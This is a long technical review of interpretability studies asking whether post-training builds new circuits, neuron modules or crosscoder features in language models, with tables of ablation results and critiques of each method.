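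About half of the attention heads that supervised fine-tuning added to the circuit were there within 100 training steps, and most stayed until the end. Under reinforcement learning, heads joined and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and few remained. Park and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning and distillation build new pathways, while reinforcement learning mostly improves how the model uses existing ones.

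Researchers tested whether the new heads mattered by setting the outputs of about 5 to 10 of them to zero in the distilled models. For comparison, they did the same to heads found only in the starting model's circuit and to heads from a circuit for trivia questions. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AMC is an easier mathematics competition.

| Distilled model | Heads disabled | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
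|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | new reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | starting model's heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | new reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | starting model's heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | trivia heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

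In the smaller model, disabling the new heads lowered every score, which supports the claim, but the effect was modest. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem. Disabling the starting model's heads lowered scores more on GPQA and AMC, and disabling the trivia heads destroyed performance.

In the larger model (7B), disabling the new heads raised the AIME 2024 score by 13.3 points and lowered only the AMC score. Disabling either of the other groups also raised AIME 2024 by at least 10 points, so noise in a short test probably explains some of the gain. Either way, the model's reasoning ability didn't depend on these particular heads, as it would if they were a module for reasoning.

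### A new component is not yet a new function

Park and colleagues describe the new heads as critical after post-training, but their other results cast doubt on their claim that these heads were negligible before it. Disabling the distilled model's reasoning heads in the 1.5B starting model lowered the starting model's AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 9.0 and its AMC score from 38.5 to 35.6. Disabling heads from the starting model's own circuit had about the same effect, with scores of 8.3 and 34.2.

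Disabling the heads that supervised fine-tuning added to the circuit had a larger effect, cutting AIME 2024, AMC and MATH scores almost to zero. But the scores listed without ablation are the starting model's, so the team seems to have run this test on that model too. If so, the heads were already essential before fine-tuning added them to the circuit.

The starting model was also an "Instruct" model, which had already been through post-training, so a head missing from its circuit might still have been active in the original base model.

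The prompts also differed, because Park and colleagues traced each model's circuit on its own opening words. The starting model began with phrases such as "To determine the", and the reasoning models with ones like "Okay, so I have this problem". For each model, the researchers used the other's opening as the corrupted input. A head that helps process or continue a chatty opening could therefore look like a new reasoning head.

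Users can switch Qwen3-8B's written reasoning on or off with a marker in the prompt. In the experiment with this model, many more attention heads entered the circuit when reasoning was off, although the weights were the same. Heads can evidently "emerge" when only the prompt changes, without further training.

Even when training adds a head to a circuit, that head may only perform a function the circuit already had, as the added heads did in the entity-tracking and indirect-object circuits.

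A network can acquire a new function without adding any component to the circuit, if existing heads pass different information to each other. Finding the same components after post-training therefore doesn't rule out new machinery. The arithmetic results are better evidence for this kind of construction than for added parts, because accuracy rose so much while the circuit's nodes changed less than its edges.

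None of the head counts above meets the test for a created module. A fair comparison would also have to run both models on the same text.

### Circuits that move without new abilities

Circuits can also change for reasons that have little to do with learning something new. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits during supervised fine-tuning of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In most runs, training also had to preserve the model's answers on a second task.

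They estimated the causal effect I of every connection before and after training, and added up the absolute changes:

distance = Σ |I_before − I_after|

They also measured stability by extracting two circuits from the *same* model, each from a different random fifth of the data, and computing the rank correlation between them. A correlation of 1 means that the two samples rank all connections identically. These are the results for Mistral 7B on two pattern-based tasks and two factual ones, with distances in units of 10⁻⁵:

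| Task | Attention distance | MLP distance | Attention stability | MLP stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a repeated name | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Facts from FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Facts from zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Attention circuits moved two to three times as far as MLP circuits. Chen and colleagues call the MLP circuits "largely inert", which is too strong, since they still moved a third to a half as far as the attention circuits. The distance for attention may also be larger simply because it is a sum, and each layer has many attention heads but only one MLP.

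In the stability columns, rankings of the attention connections from two samples of data correlated at only about 0.6 on the pattern-based tasks, with no training in between. Some of the apparent movement could therefore come from the extraction itself, and that movement is largest where the extraction is least reliable. A study that reports new heads after post-training should compare their number with how many appear when only the sample changes.

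Real changes to a circuit don't necessarily give the model a new ability. Circuits changed less on tasks the model had already mastered, but they still changed. Training replaced many important components in the circuit for choosing the right pronoun for a name, even though the model started at over 85% accuracy. In another test, the circuit changed significantly although the model started at 100%.

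Chen and colleagues found that more training data didn't move circuits further from where they began. When they increased the number of fine-tuning examples for identifying an indirect object from 500 to 100,000, the accuracy gain rose from 28.5 to 36.1 points, while the attention distance fell from 1.57 to 1.50. This was one narrow task under supervised fine-tuning, but it weakens the assumption that longer post-training must reorganise a network more.

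One experiment counts against the simplest version of the reuse view, in which training just strengthens the existing circuit. Researchers froze most of the network and trained only 800 components, chosen from the base model's arithmetic circuit. This worked about as well as training 800 random components. They then took the components from the circuit that ordinary fine-tuning had produced, returned to the original model and trained only those, which gave clearly better accuracy. The original circuit was therefore a poor guide to which components training needed to change, even though they all already existed in the base model.

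### Concentrating a behaviour on purpose

Whether post-training *can* gather a behaviour into a few components is a separate question from whether it normally does. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trained models specifically to gather behaviours in this way. Each round removes the 30% of remaining connections with the smallest estimated effect, then trains a small set of added weights so that the model's output through the connections that are left matches the original output. The procedure keeps the cut only if task accuracy stays within 5 percentage points of the full model's and prediction of unrelated text gets no more than 5% worse. Otherwise, it restores the previous state and tries a smaller cut.

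Senthil Kumar applied this to four simple behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion weights. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the final circuit was smaller than the best one that a standard search found in the unchanged model. On average it was 8.1 times smaller. Running the same procedure without training any weights gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 cases, so most of the reduction came from retraining.

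The average reduction was about 18-fold for continuing a repeated sequence and for identifying an indirect object, but only 2.7-fold for completing Python documentation. In one small Qwen model, the retrained circuit for the Python task had 1,877 connections, more than the 798 in the unchanged model.

Unlike the experiment, ordinary post-training rewards certain answers regardless of how many components produce them. Senthil Kumar cites work in which reinforcement learning spread a behaviour's estimated effect over more of the network. The experiment makes it more plausible that developers could deliberately produce compact modules, but it gives no reason to expect them in a normal assistant.

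It also gives a clear case of a circuit changing while its function stays the same, because the model was trained to reproduce its original output. For identifying indirect objects, the condensed circuit used 24 heads, 17 of which had known roles from earlier research. A comparable circuit in the unchanged model needed 61 heads, 36 of which had no known role. Someone comparing only the two lists of heads would see a major reorganisation.

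### Moving reasoning patterns into a base model

Reasoning training might leave individual components much as they were and change the order in which a model uses them over a long answer. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, looked for this kind of change. They had models write out their reasoning on mathematics and general-knowledge problems, and recorded the internal state at the end of each sentence. They compressed every state into a shorter list of numbers, z, and fitted a system that switches between several regimes:

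z(next sentence) = A_s · z(this sentence) + b_s + noise

Here s is the current regime, and each regime has its own A and b. A table of probabilities describes how the system moves between regimes, which the researchers call latent policy states. They compared three base models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Each entry gives the base model's value and then the reasoning model's, averaged over four sets of problems:

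| Base model | Effective number of states | Chance of staying in a state | Distance from uniform switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.60 |

Harrasse and colleagues emphasise the last column, where all four reasoning models score higher, and interpret the higher scores as more differentiated transitions between states. But the column adds little to the other two. If a system stays in its state with probability p and otherwise moves to each of the remaining K − 1 states equally often, its distance from uniform switching is exactly p − 1/K. With the table's averages, this formula reproduces all eight distances to within 0.02. So the reasoning models stay in a state for longer, or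 use more states, and these averages are little evidence of a more elaborate sequence of steps.

The fitted system predicted the next state much less well when the regimes' labels were shuffled, which shows that the regimes describe the trajectories well. Shuffling changes only the fitted system, not the language model, so it can't show that the model depends on the regimes. The same difference between base and reasoning models also appeared in a comparison limited to problems that both had solved.

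The transplant experiment by Harrasse and colleagues is more relevant to whether training built something. They report that moving the reasoning models' dynamics into base models improved the base models' performance on difficult problems. The base models didn't follow these dynamics on their own, which suggests that training had added something. But the base models' own layers turned the altered states into better answers, so much of the machinery for carrying out the steps must already have been there. Results from steering a base model are ambiguous in the same way.

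A successful transplant therefore favours the view that the base model could already perform the reasoning steps, but leaves open whether the control over their order is new. Harrasse and colleagues lean towards reuse for this control too, suggesting that RLVR rewards a model for sticking to a coherent strategy and so amplifies and stabilises structure the base model already has. This explanation doesn't directly cover the three distilled models, which learned from another model's written reasoning.

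A more informative experiment would fit the dynamics to the base model's own successful answers and transplant those dynamics instead. If they helped as much as the reasoning model's dynamics, the base model must already have had the pattern but failed to follow it reliably. If they helped less, training more likely added something new.

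## Separate parts for language, math and social reasoning

Post-training can only have built separate parts for logic, mathematics or ethics if finished models contain such parts, and studies of one task at a time can't show whether they do. Han and colleagues compared many tasks at once, looking in language models for a division found in the human brain. The brain has distinct networks for language, formal reasoning such as mathematics and logic, reasoning about other people's minds, and reasoning about physical objects.

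### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Eight of the tasks concern language, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Twenty concern formal reasoning: nine on arithmetic, four on logic and seven on code and simple algorithms. Nine are physical, such as predicting whether a rubber duck floats, and nine are social, such as naming the feelings of someone who has just lost a competition.

Each task consists of pairs of prompts, usually about 1,000, that differ in one detail that changes the right answer, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For every MLP neuron, the researchers computed the same kind of score that the arithmetic study used for connections:

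attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) · gradient

Here z is the neuron's activity on each prompt, and the gradient measures how much a small change in that activity would shift the model's preference between the two answers. A neuron scores high only if it responds differently to the two prompts and also affects the answer. For example, many neurons respond differently to "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", but only some influence the choice between "are" and "is".

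The team took these measurements at the last position of the prompt, summed them over all pairs, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The six models came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and had 24 to 123 billion weights. The team counted a task for a model only if the model got both prompts right in at least 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

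### How separate the neurons are

The overlap figures are Jaccard indices, the measure that Kong and colleagues used for connections. Here the index is the share of all listed neurons that appear on both tasks' lists. It averaged 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two from different domains. If two tasks have 1,000 top neurons each and share 229, the lists contain 1,771 different neurons, and 229/1,771 is 12.9%. An overlap of 3.0% corresponds to sharing 58. So tasks from the same domain typically share a little under a quarter of their top neurons, and tasks from different domains about one in seventeen.

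A domain is therefore a loose group of overlapping sets of neurons. More than three-quarters of a task's top neurons are missing from the list for a typical other task in the same domain. Tasks from different domains also overlap, about 60 times as much as chance would predict. Two random lists of this size would share about one neuron in a thousand, a Jaccard index of 0.05%.

The average accuracy losses given earlier, 25.9 percentage points within a domain and 2.5 across domains, come from all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. For each pair, the researchers ran the model on one task and gave the other task's top neurons the activity they would have had on the alternative prompt. The results for each domain, in percent for overlap and percentage points for accuracy, were:

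| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on own domain's tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss caused by other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning accounts for most of the weight in the overall average because it supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average accuracy loss would be 19.1 points. Language is the most clearly separated domain, since interfering with its neurons hardly affects the other domains. Separation is weakest for social reasoning, where overlap within the domain was significantly higher than overlap with other domains, but the difference in accuracy losses was not significant in either direction (p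 = 0.074 and 0.146).

The general pattern held in each of the six models. For example, when a 32-billion-weight Qwen model without its language neurons was asked how a rubber band ages in a hot car, its answer had correct physics but contained grammatical errors and misspelled words. Without its physical-reasoning neurons, the model produced fluent sentences with wrong conclusions.

### Shared topics and shared formats

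Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, so the grouping might mostly reflect the topic of the prompts rather than the computation. Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks without the domain labels, using either neuron overlap or one of several measures of similarity in wording or meaning. They scored how well each clustering matched the four domains on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best text measure, which compares the meaning of whole sentences, scored 0.39.

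Belonging to the same domain also predicted higher neuron overlap after the team controlled for text similarity. The effect was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with the three cruder text measures but only 0.14 with the sentence-level one, so similarity in meaning accounts for a good part of the grouping.

Seven of the nine physical tasks, one emotion task and both tasks on social norms use a common template with two worked examples. Neurons that handle the template could also raise the overlap among these tasks without doing any physical or social reasoning.

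The researchers also ran the whole procedure on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. It got both prompts of a pair right 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social tasks. The three reasoning scores are below chance because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts. The neurons for language were distinct from the rest, but those for the three kinds of reasoning were not distinct from one another. Without the language tasks, the difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap was small and only borderline significant.

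This is good evidence that the datasets and the scoring method don't produce the four groups by themselves. It is weaker evidence that topic doesn't contribute to the groups, since a model this small may also represent topics in less detail than the large models do.

### No organ for logic or ethics

Arithmetic, logic and code all fall in the formal domain because the same brain network supports them, and the models' neurons largely fit this grouping. Mathematics and code shared substantially more neurons with each other than either did with physical reasoning. This is evidence against a separate module for each subject, but smaller modules may exist inside the domain. For example, arithmetic problems drew on the same neurons whether they were written in digits or in words. The clustering also stopped at four groups, so it could not have split logic from arithmetic without merging other domains.

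Moral judgement has no domain of its own in this scheme. Two of the nine social tasks involve norms. In one, the model judges whether an act is moral, such as letting a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake. In the other, it judges whether an act is appropriate, such as opening a parcel addressed to a sibling. The researchers grouped both with tasks about inferring emotions, beliefs and social roles because they assumed the brain's theory-of-mind network would handle them. They acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks haven't been tested in human brains. Social reasoning also gave the weakest results, so the study doesn't support the idea of an ethics module, though it wasn't designed to look for one.

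None of the tasks tests truthfulness. The closest one involves deciding whether someone who sees a candle inside a bakery believes the candle is there, so it tests reasoning about another person's belief.

The top neurons for the four domains are largely distinct, but most of them are intermingled in the same middle and late layers. Only language neurons are also common in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that the early layers parse the text and the reasoning neurons then work on the result.

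### How the method can produce or hide modules

The separation depends heavily on how many neurons a researcher keeps. The overlaps below are percentages averaged over the six models. The accuracy losses are in percentage points and are for the 32-billion-weight Qwen model.

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
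|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 1.4 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The model seems to have nearly separate modules when the cut-off is strictest. With the loosest cut-off, most of the overlap within a domain also exists across domains, and interfering with one domain does real damage to the others. Both descriptions fit because the network has a small number of specialised neurons and many more that serve several domains.

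The type of ablation matters at least as much. Replacing a neuron's activity with its activity from the alternative prompt does more than disable the neuron, because the new activity favors the wrong answer. In the Qwen model, this lowered performance on other formal-reasoning tasks by 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 points when the same neurons were set to their average activity and 6.2 when they were set to zero. The three losses, in the same order, were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points for physical reasoning and 5.6, 1.9 and 1.5 for social reasoning.

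Same-domain losses were larger than cross-domain losses with all three methods, so the specialisation is real. But the model depends on these neurons much less than the headline figure of 25.9 suggests. Khemais's distinction between contrast and level applies here, because the neurons carry much of the difference between one problem and another, but the model can usually solve the problem without them. They meet the requirement that disabling them damages performance on the task, though by a fairly small margin.

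### Large parts and small parts

A researcher who studies attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks may find no modules at all. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined five models with up to 4 billion weights, both at that level and at the level of single neurons within the feed-forward blocks. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the easy and hard parts of a school science test.

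For each example, they kept the 10% of units with the highest estimated effect. The circuit for a task then consisted of all units that appeared in at least half of its examples. They used three measures:

- *Reuse* is the average share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- *Necessity* is the accuracy left after removing a random set of matching size and type, minus the accuracy left after removing the circuit, divided by the model's normal accuracy.
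- The *specificity gap* is the loss on a task from removing its own circuit, minus the average loss on it from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

They estimated effects with EAP-IG, the averaged-gradient method from the arithmetic study, and with relevance patching (RelP). RelP changes how the gradient passes back through the network so that the estimates approximate real patching more closely.

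| Units | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

When circuits were made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. The reason is clear in Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads and 26 feed-forward blocks. The circuits that EAP-IG found for addition examples included, on average, nearly 24 of those blocks and almost no heads. Removing that many blocks would ruin performance on any task, so this test was very unlikely to find a module even if each block contained several.

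Addition was a partial exception. The researchers kept only components that appeared in every example, then removed those that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit. Addition lost 95% of its accuracy, and the other tasks lost 25%.

Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, as Han and colleagues also found, but most of the neurons that matter for one example of a task don't matter for most other examples. Han's team added up scores over all examples, which can hide this. Suppose one neuron contributes 0.01 to each of 1,000 examples, and another contributes 5 to only three. The totals are 10 and 15, so a ranking by total puts the second neuron first, while a rule based on how often a neuron appears could keep the first and would drop the second. A list of a task's top neurons may therefore mix neurons that the task always uses with neurons that matter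 for only a few examples.

The parts common to all examples of a task may not produce the answer either. Removing the shared neurons for indirect object identification left the models' accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features from a sparse dictionary method. Removing the 256 shared features again did not reduce accuracy, but removing each example's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the right name. They conclude that the shared features encode the prompt's template, while the features that pick out the name differ from one example to the next.

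The two ways of estimating effects also identified different units as important. For the same task and model, their circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.16 for neurons and 0.23 for heads and blocks. The EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 for heads and blocks, so at that level changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Comparisons of a base model with its post-trained version should therefore use the same method on both, because a difference in method may look like a new module.

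### Letting an algorithm draw the boundaries

Researchers can also search for modules without choosing the tasks in advance. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, recorded how active each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models was on a varied set of texts. Their algorithm then sorted neurons and texts into matching groups so as to maximise

L = ξ · B

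The term ξ is the average activity of neurons on the texts in their own group. B is a balance score that penalises very small groups:

B = K / Σ (1 / (neurons in the group × texts in the group)),

where K is the number of groups and the sum runs over all of them. If two groups each contain 50 pairs of a neuron and a text, B is 50. If they contain 90 and 10, B is 18, so the uneven division wins only if its average activity is about 2.8 times as high. A model with one large module and one small one could therefore end up with a more even division than it really has.

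The method also assigns each neuron to exactly one group, although earlier researchers had found a great deal of overlap between neurons with different functions. The groups are therefore separate partly because the method makes them so. Yu and colleagues report a clear pattern of strong activity within matching groups and weak activity elsewhere, but this too is partly a result of the method, because the algorithm searches for groups that fit that pattern.

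Predicting the category of new texts is a fairer test. In the 7-billion-weight model, average activity in 20 groups predicted the category with 82% accuracy, but groups from K-means, a standard clustering method, reached 79% to 80%. The groups contain information about topic, but groups with quite different boundaries would predict it almost as well.

### Before or after post-training

Han and colleagues argue that the modules form because predicting text can require several abilities at once. Predicting the end of a detective novel, for example, may require deduction, an understanding of motives and some physics. Separate neurons keep these computations from interfering with one another and let training improve one ability without damaging another. Training doesn't penalise a model for using more neurons, so saving energy, a common explanation for specialised regions in the brain, can't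 be the reason.

On this account, the modules form during pretraining, but the experiment can't confirm that because all six large models had been instruction-tuned. Post-training on a mixture of mathematics, code and conversation would create the same pressure to avoid interference. The researchers chose tuned models because these perform the tasks reliably, and they rely on earlier work to claim that circuits largely survive tuning. That work includes the entity-tracking study, which left every feed-forward block in place and so provides little evidence about the neurons that make up these modules.

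Han and colleagues also cite Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) as evidence that circuits survive. By their account, that study found some separation between circuits for grammar and word meaning and those for reasoning and recalling facts, but treated all reasoning as one category. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a contrast that neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language network. As Han and colleagues summarise it, the method found neurons that language tasks need, but gave mixed results for reasoning. Both findings fit the pattern that language separates most cleanly, but neither, as described, shows when the reasoning modules formed.

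In Han's experiment, the three reasoning domains separated in every model except GPT-2, the only base model. This could be because GPT-2 had no post-training, because it is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the others, or because it can't do the reasoning tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether post-training creates the division.

Checkpoints from pretraining would be more informative. Li and Subramani examined ten checkpoints from OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, but only at the level of heads and blocks, where their method finds little specificity anyway. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, when 44% to 67% of the circuits' components were shared across at least 95% of examples. It then declined.

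During the last stage of pretraining, on about 51 billion tokens of selected data, accuracy on the colour questions rose from 38% to 98%. The necessity of the circuit for indirect object identification, which had been 50% to 70% since about 9 billion tokens, fell to between 9% and 13%. As with midtraining in Olmo 3, a short final stage may thus shape much of a finished base model's organisation.

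The most direct evidence on dating comes from two pairs of models that Li and Subramani list side by side without comparing them. These are the specificity gaps for single neurons, in percentage points:

| Model | EAP-IG, set to zero | EAP-IG, set to average | RelP, set to zero | RelP, set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 26.0 | 34.2 | 17.9 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruct | 31.4 | 35.6 | 34.0 | 33.9 |
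| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 19.9 | 32.2 | 17.5 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 26.4 | 34.4 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Both base models already have neurons that matter much more for their own task than for others, so post-training did not create this specialisation. Post-training may have strengthened it, since the gap is larger in the instruct version in all eight comparisons. The gap grows by 5 to 16 points when the researchers set neurons to zero but by only 1 to 5 when they set them to their average activation, which suggests that much of the increase comes from how the two versions respond to an unusual intervention. Gemma's instruct version also answers more questions correctly before any neurons are changed, so it has more accuracy to lose.

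The comparison suggests that task-specific neurons originate in pretraining, at least in small models. However, Li and Subramani searched each model separately, so the base and instruct versions could have equally specific circuits made of different neurons. The figures are also averages, and results differed widely between tasks. The base version of Gemma showed no gap on Boolean logic, but it did little better than guessing on that task. No task involved social or moral reasoning, the domain where Han and colleagues found the weakest separation even in much larger models.

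## Features that appear only after post-training

A crosscoder avoids the problem of separate searches by analysing the base model and its post-trained version together. It produces a single list of features and measures how strongly each one appears in each model. A feature that appears only in the post-trained model is a natural candidate for something post-training built.

### One dictionary for two models

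A crosscoder is itself a small neural network. Researchers run the base model and the tuned model on the same text and record both internal states at the same layer. An encoder turns each pair of states into a list of feature activities f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds both states from that one list:

base state ≈ Σ f_j · d_j,base + constant

tuned state ≈ Σ f_j · d_j,tuned + constant

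The two models share the activities, but each has its own direction d for every feature. If a feature doesn't help to rebuild the base model's state, its base direction should shrink towards zero length. Researchers measure this with the relative decoder norm:

R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

Here ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. An R near 0 means the feature appears only in the tuned model, an R near 0.5 means it is about equally strong in both, and an R near 1 means it appears only in the base model. R compares only lengths, so a feature with an R of 0.5 may still point in different directions in the two models.

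### Why most of the apparent new features were false

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at the middle layer. A standard crosscoder with a dictionary of 73,728 features found 3,176 "chat-only" features, whose base direction was at most about a fifth as long as the chat direction. Most of these features also existed in the base model.

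The errors come from the L1 penalty, which keeps the list of active features short. For each feature, it adds a cost of

f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖).

If a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, the crosscoder's sparsity penalty can shrink the concept's base-model direction to zero even though the base model still represents it. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model, which creates a false chat-only feature. The penalty doesn't discourage this split because it is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. For example, if the concept has an activity of 3 and a direction of length 1 in both models, the penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 for one shared feature and 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6 for two separate features.

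To detect such errors, Minder and colleagues calculated the multiple of each chat-only feature that best fitted the base model's states, then divided it by the multiple that best fitted the chat model's states. A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The ratio was above 0.6 for 2,132 of the 3,176 features.

They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which drops the penalty on length and keeps only a fixed number of the most active features in each batch of text. Splitting a concept now takes up two places instead of one, so training discourages it. The team repeated the comparison on other pairs of models, two of which show the effect of further training on a model that had already been through post-training:

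| Comparison | Tuned-only features, L1 | Of which false | Tuned-only features, BatchTopK | Of which false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, before and after long reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

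In Gemma, the 134 remaining features are about 0.2% of the dictionary, while 85% of its features have directions of similar length in both models. The number depends on the cut-off. In the same BatchTopK dictionary, 301 features had a ratio below 0.2 and 979 below 0.4.

Given the zeros in the last two rows, the further training evidently added no prominent features, but it may have added minor ones that the crosscoder missed. A BatchTopK crosscoder favours shared features, because a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models lowers the total error more than one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Small changes may therefore never get a feature of their own.

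*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports a similar distribution after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with most features near 0.5 and roughly exponentially fewer towards either end. Pretraining changes features in more basic ways. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints of the 1-billion-weight Pythia model after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Early features often respond to particular words, and later ones to abstract grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs.

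### What the chat-only features do

Gemma's chat-only features mostly concern conversations between an assistant and a user. Some respond when the user states something false, leaves out necessary information, tells a joke or asks for an answer of a certain length. One reached an activity of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to track questions about the model itself.

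Several features relate to refusal, each with its own trigger. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responded strongly to a user who said they disliked French people, but not at all to a question about building a bomb. When Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with the harmful-instructions feature and asked it how to make cheese, the model first declined, citing complexity and safety, then gave some general information.

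About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. These markers matter only in conversations, so they are probably more useful to a chat model than to a base model.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the team took the base model's state at the middle layer, added features from the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the next-token probabilities still differed from those of the unaltered chat model. Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over the first few tokens. The team also ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK features and added each half separately. Over the first few tokens, the higher-ranked half closed 50% of the gap and the lower-ranked half only 6%.

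Copying the chat model's whole state at only the template tokens worked as well as or slightly better than adding the higher-ranked half. Much of what distinguishes the chat model therefore passes through those few positions.

However, the new features capture only part of what post-training changed. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's state that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. The features account for the opening of an answer better than the rest.

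### Old directions in new contexts

A feature can be genuinely chat-only without being a new representation. If both models represent a concept along the same direction, but the chat model also activates it in conversations where the base model doesn't, even a perfect crosscoder would need a chat-only feature to account for the extra activity. As in the patching example, the result looks the same whether post-training created a new feature or made an existing one activate in more contexts. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation of their method.

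Signs of such reuse appeared in the L1 crosscoder. In 109 cases, a chat-only feature pointed in almost the same direction as a base-only one, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some of these pairs were active on the same text, as expected of a split feature. But about 60% were active mainly on different texts, which suggests that both models encode the concept similarly but use it in different contexts.

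In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only feature came this close to a shared or base-only one. That is some evidence that post-training creates new directions, but the threshold is strict. Even among features that both models share, only 61% had base and chat versions this close to each other. The evaluation-awareness direction in Olmo 3 would also have missed the threshold. A chat-only feature could therefore still be an old direction that post-training rotated somewhat.

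### Small changes and narrow training

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) adapted the crosscoder to detect changes that the ordinary version tends to miss. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the two models, and trained those features to predict the difference between the models' states. They tested this on ten models, each fine-tuned to have one unusual trait, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice.

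One to three features were usually enough to account for the trait. When the team compared a model with itself, every relative norm in the reserved part of the dictionary stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences. Using a BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 active features, the team found a relevant feature for only four of the ten models, which is another reason for caution about the zeros above.

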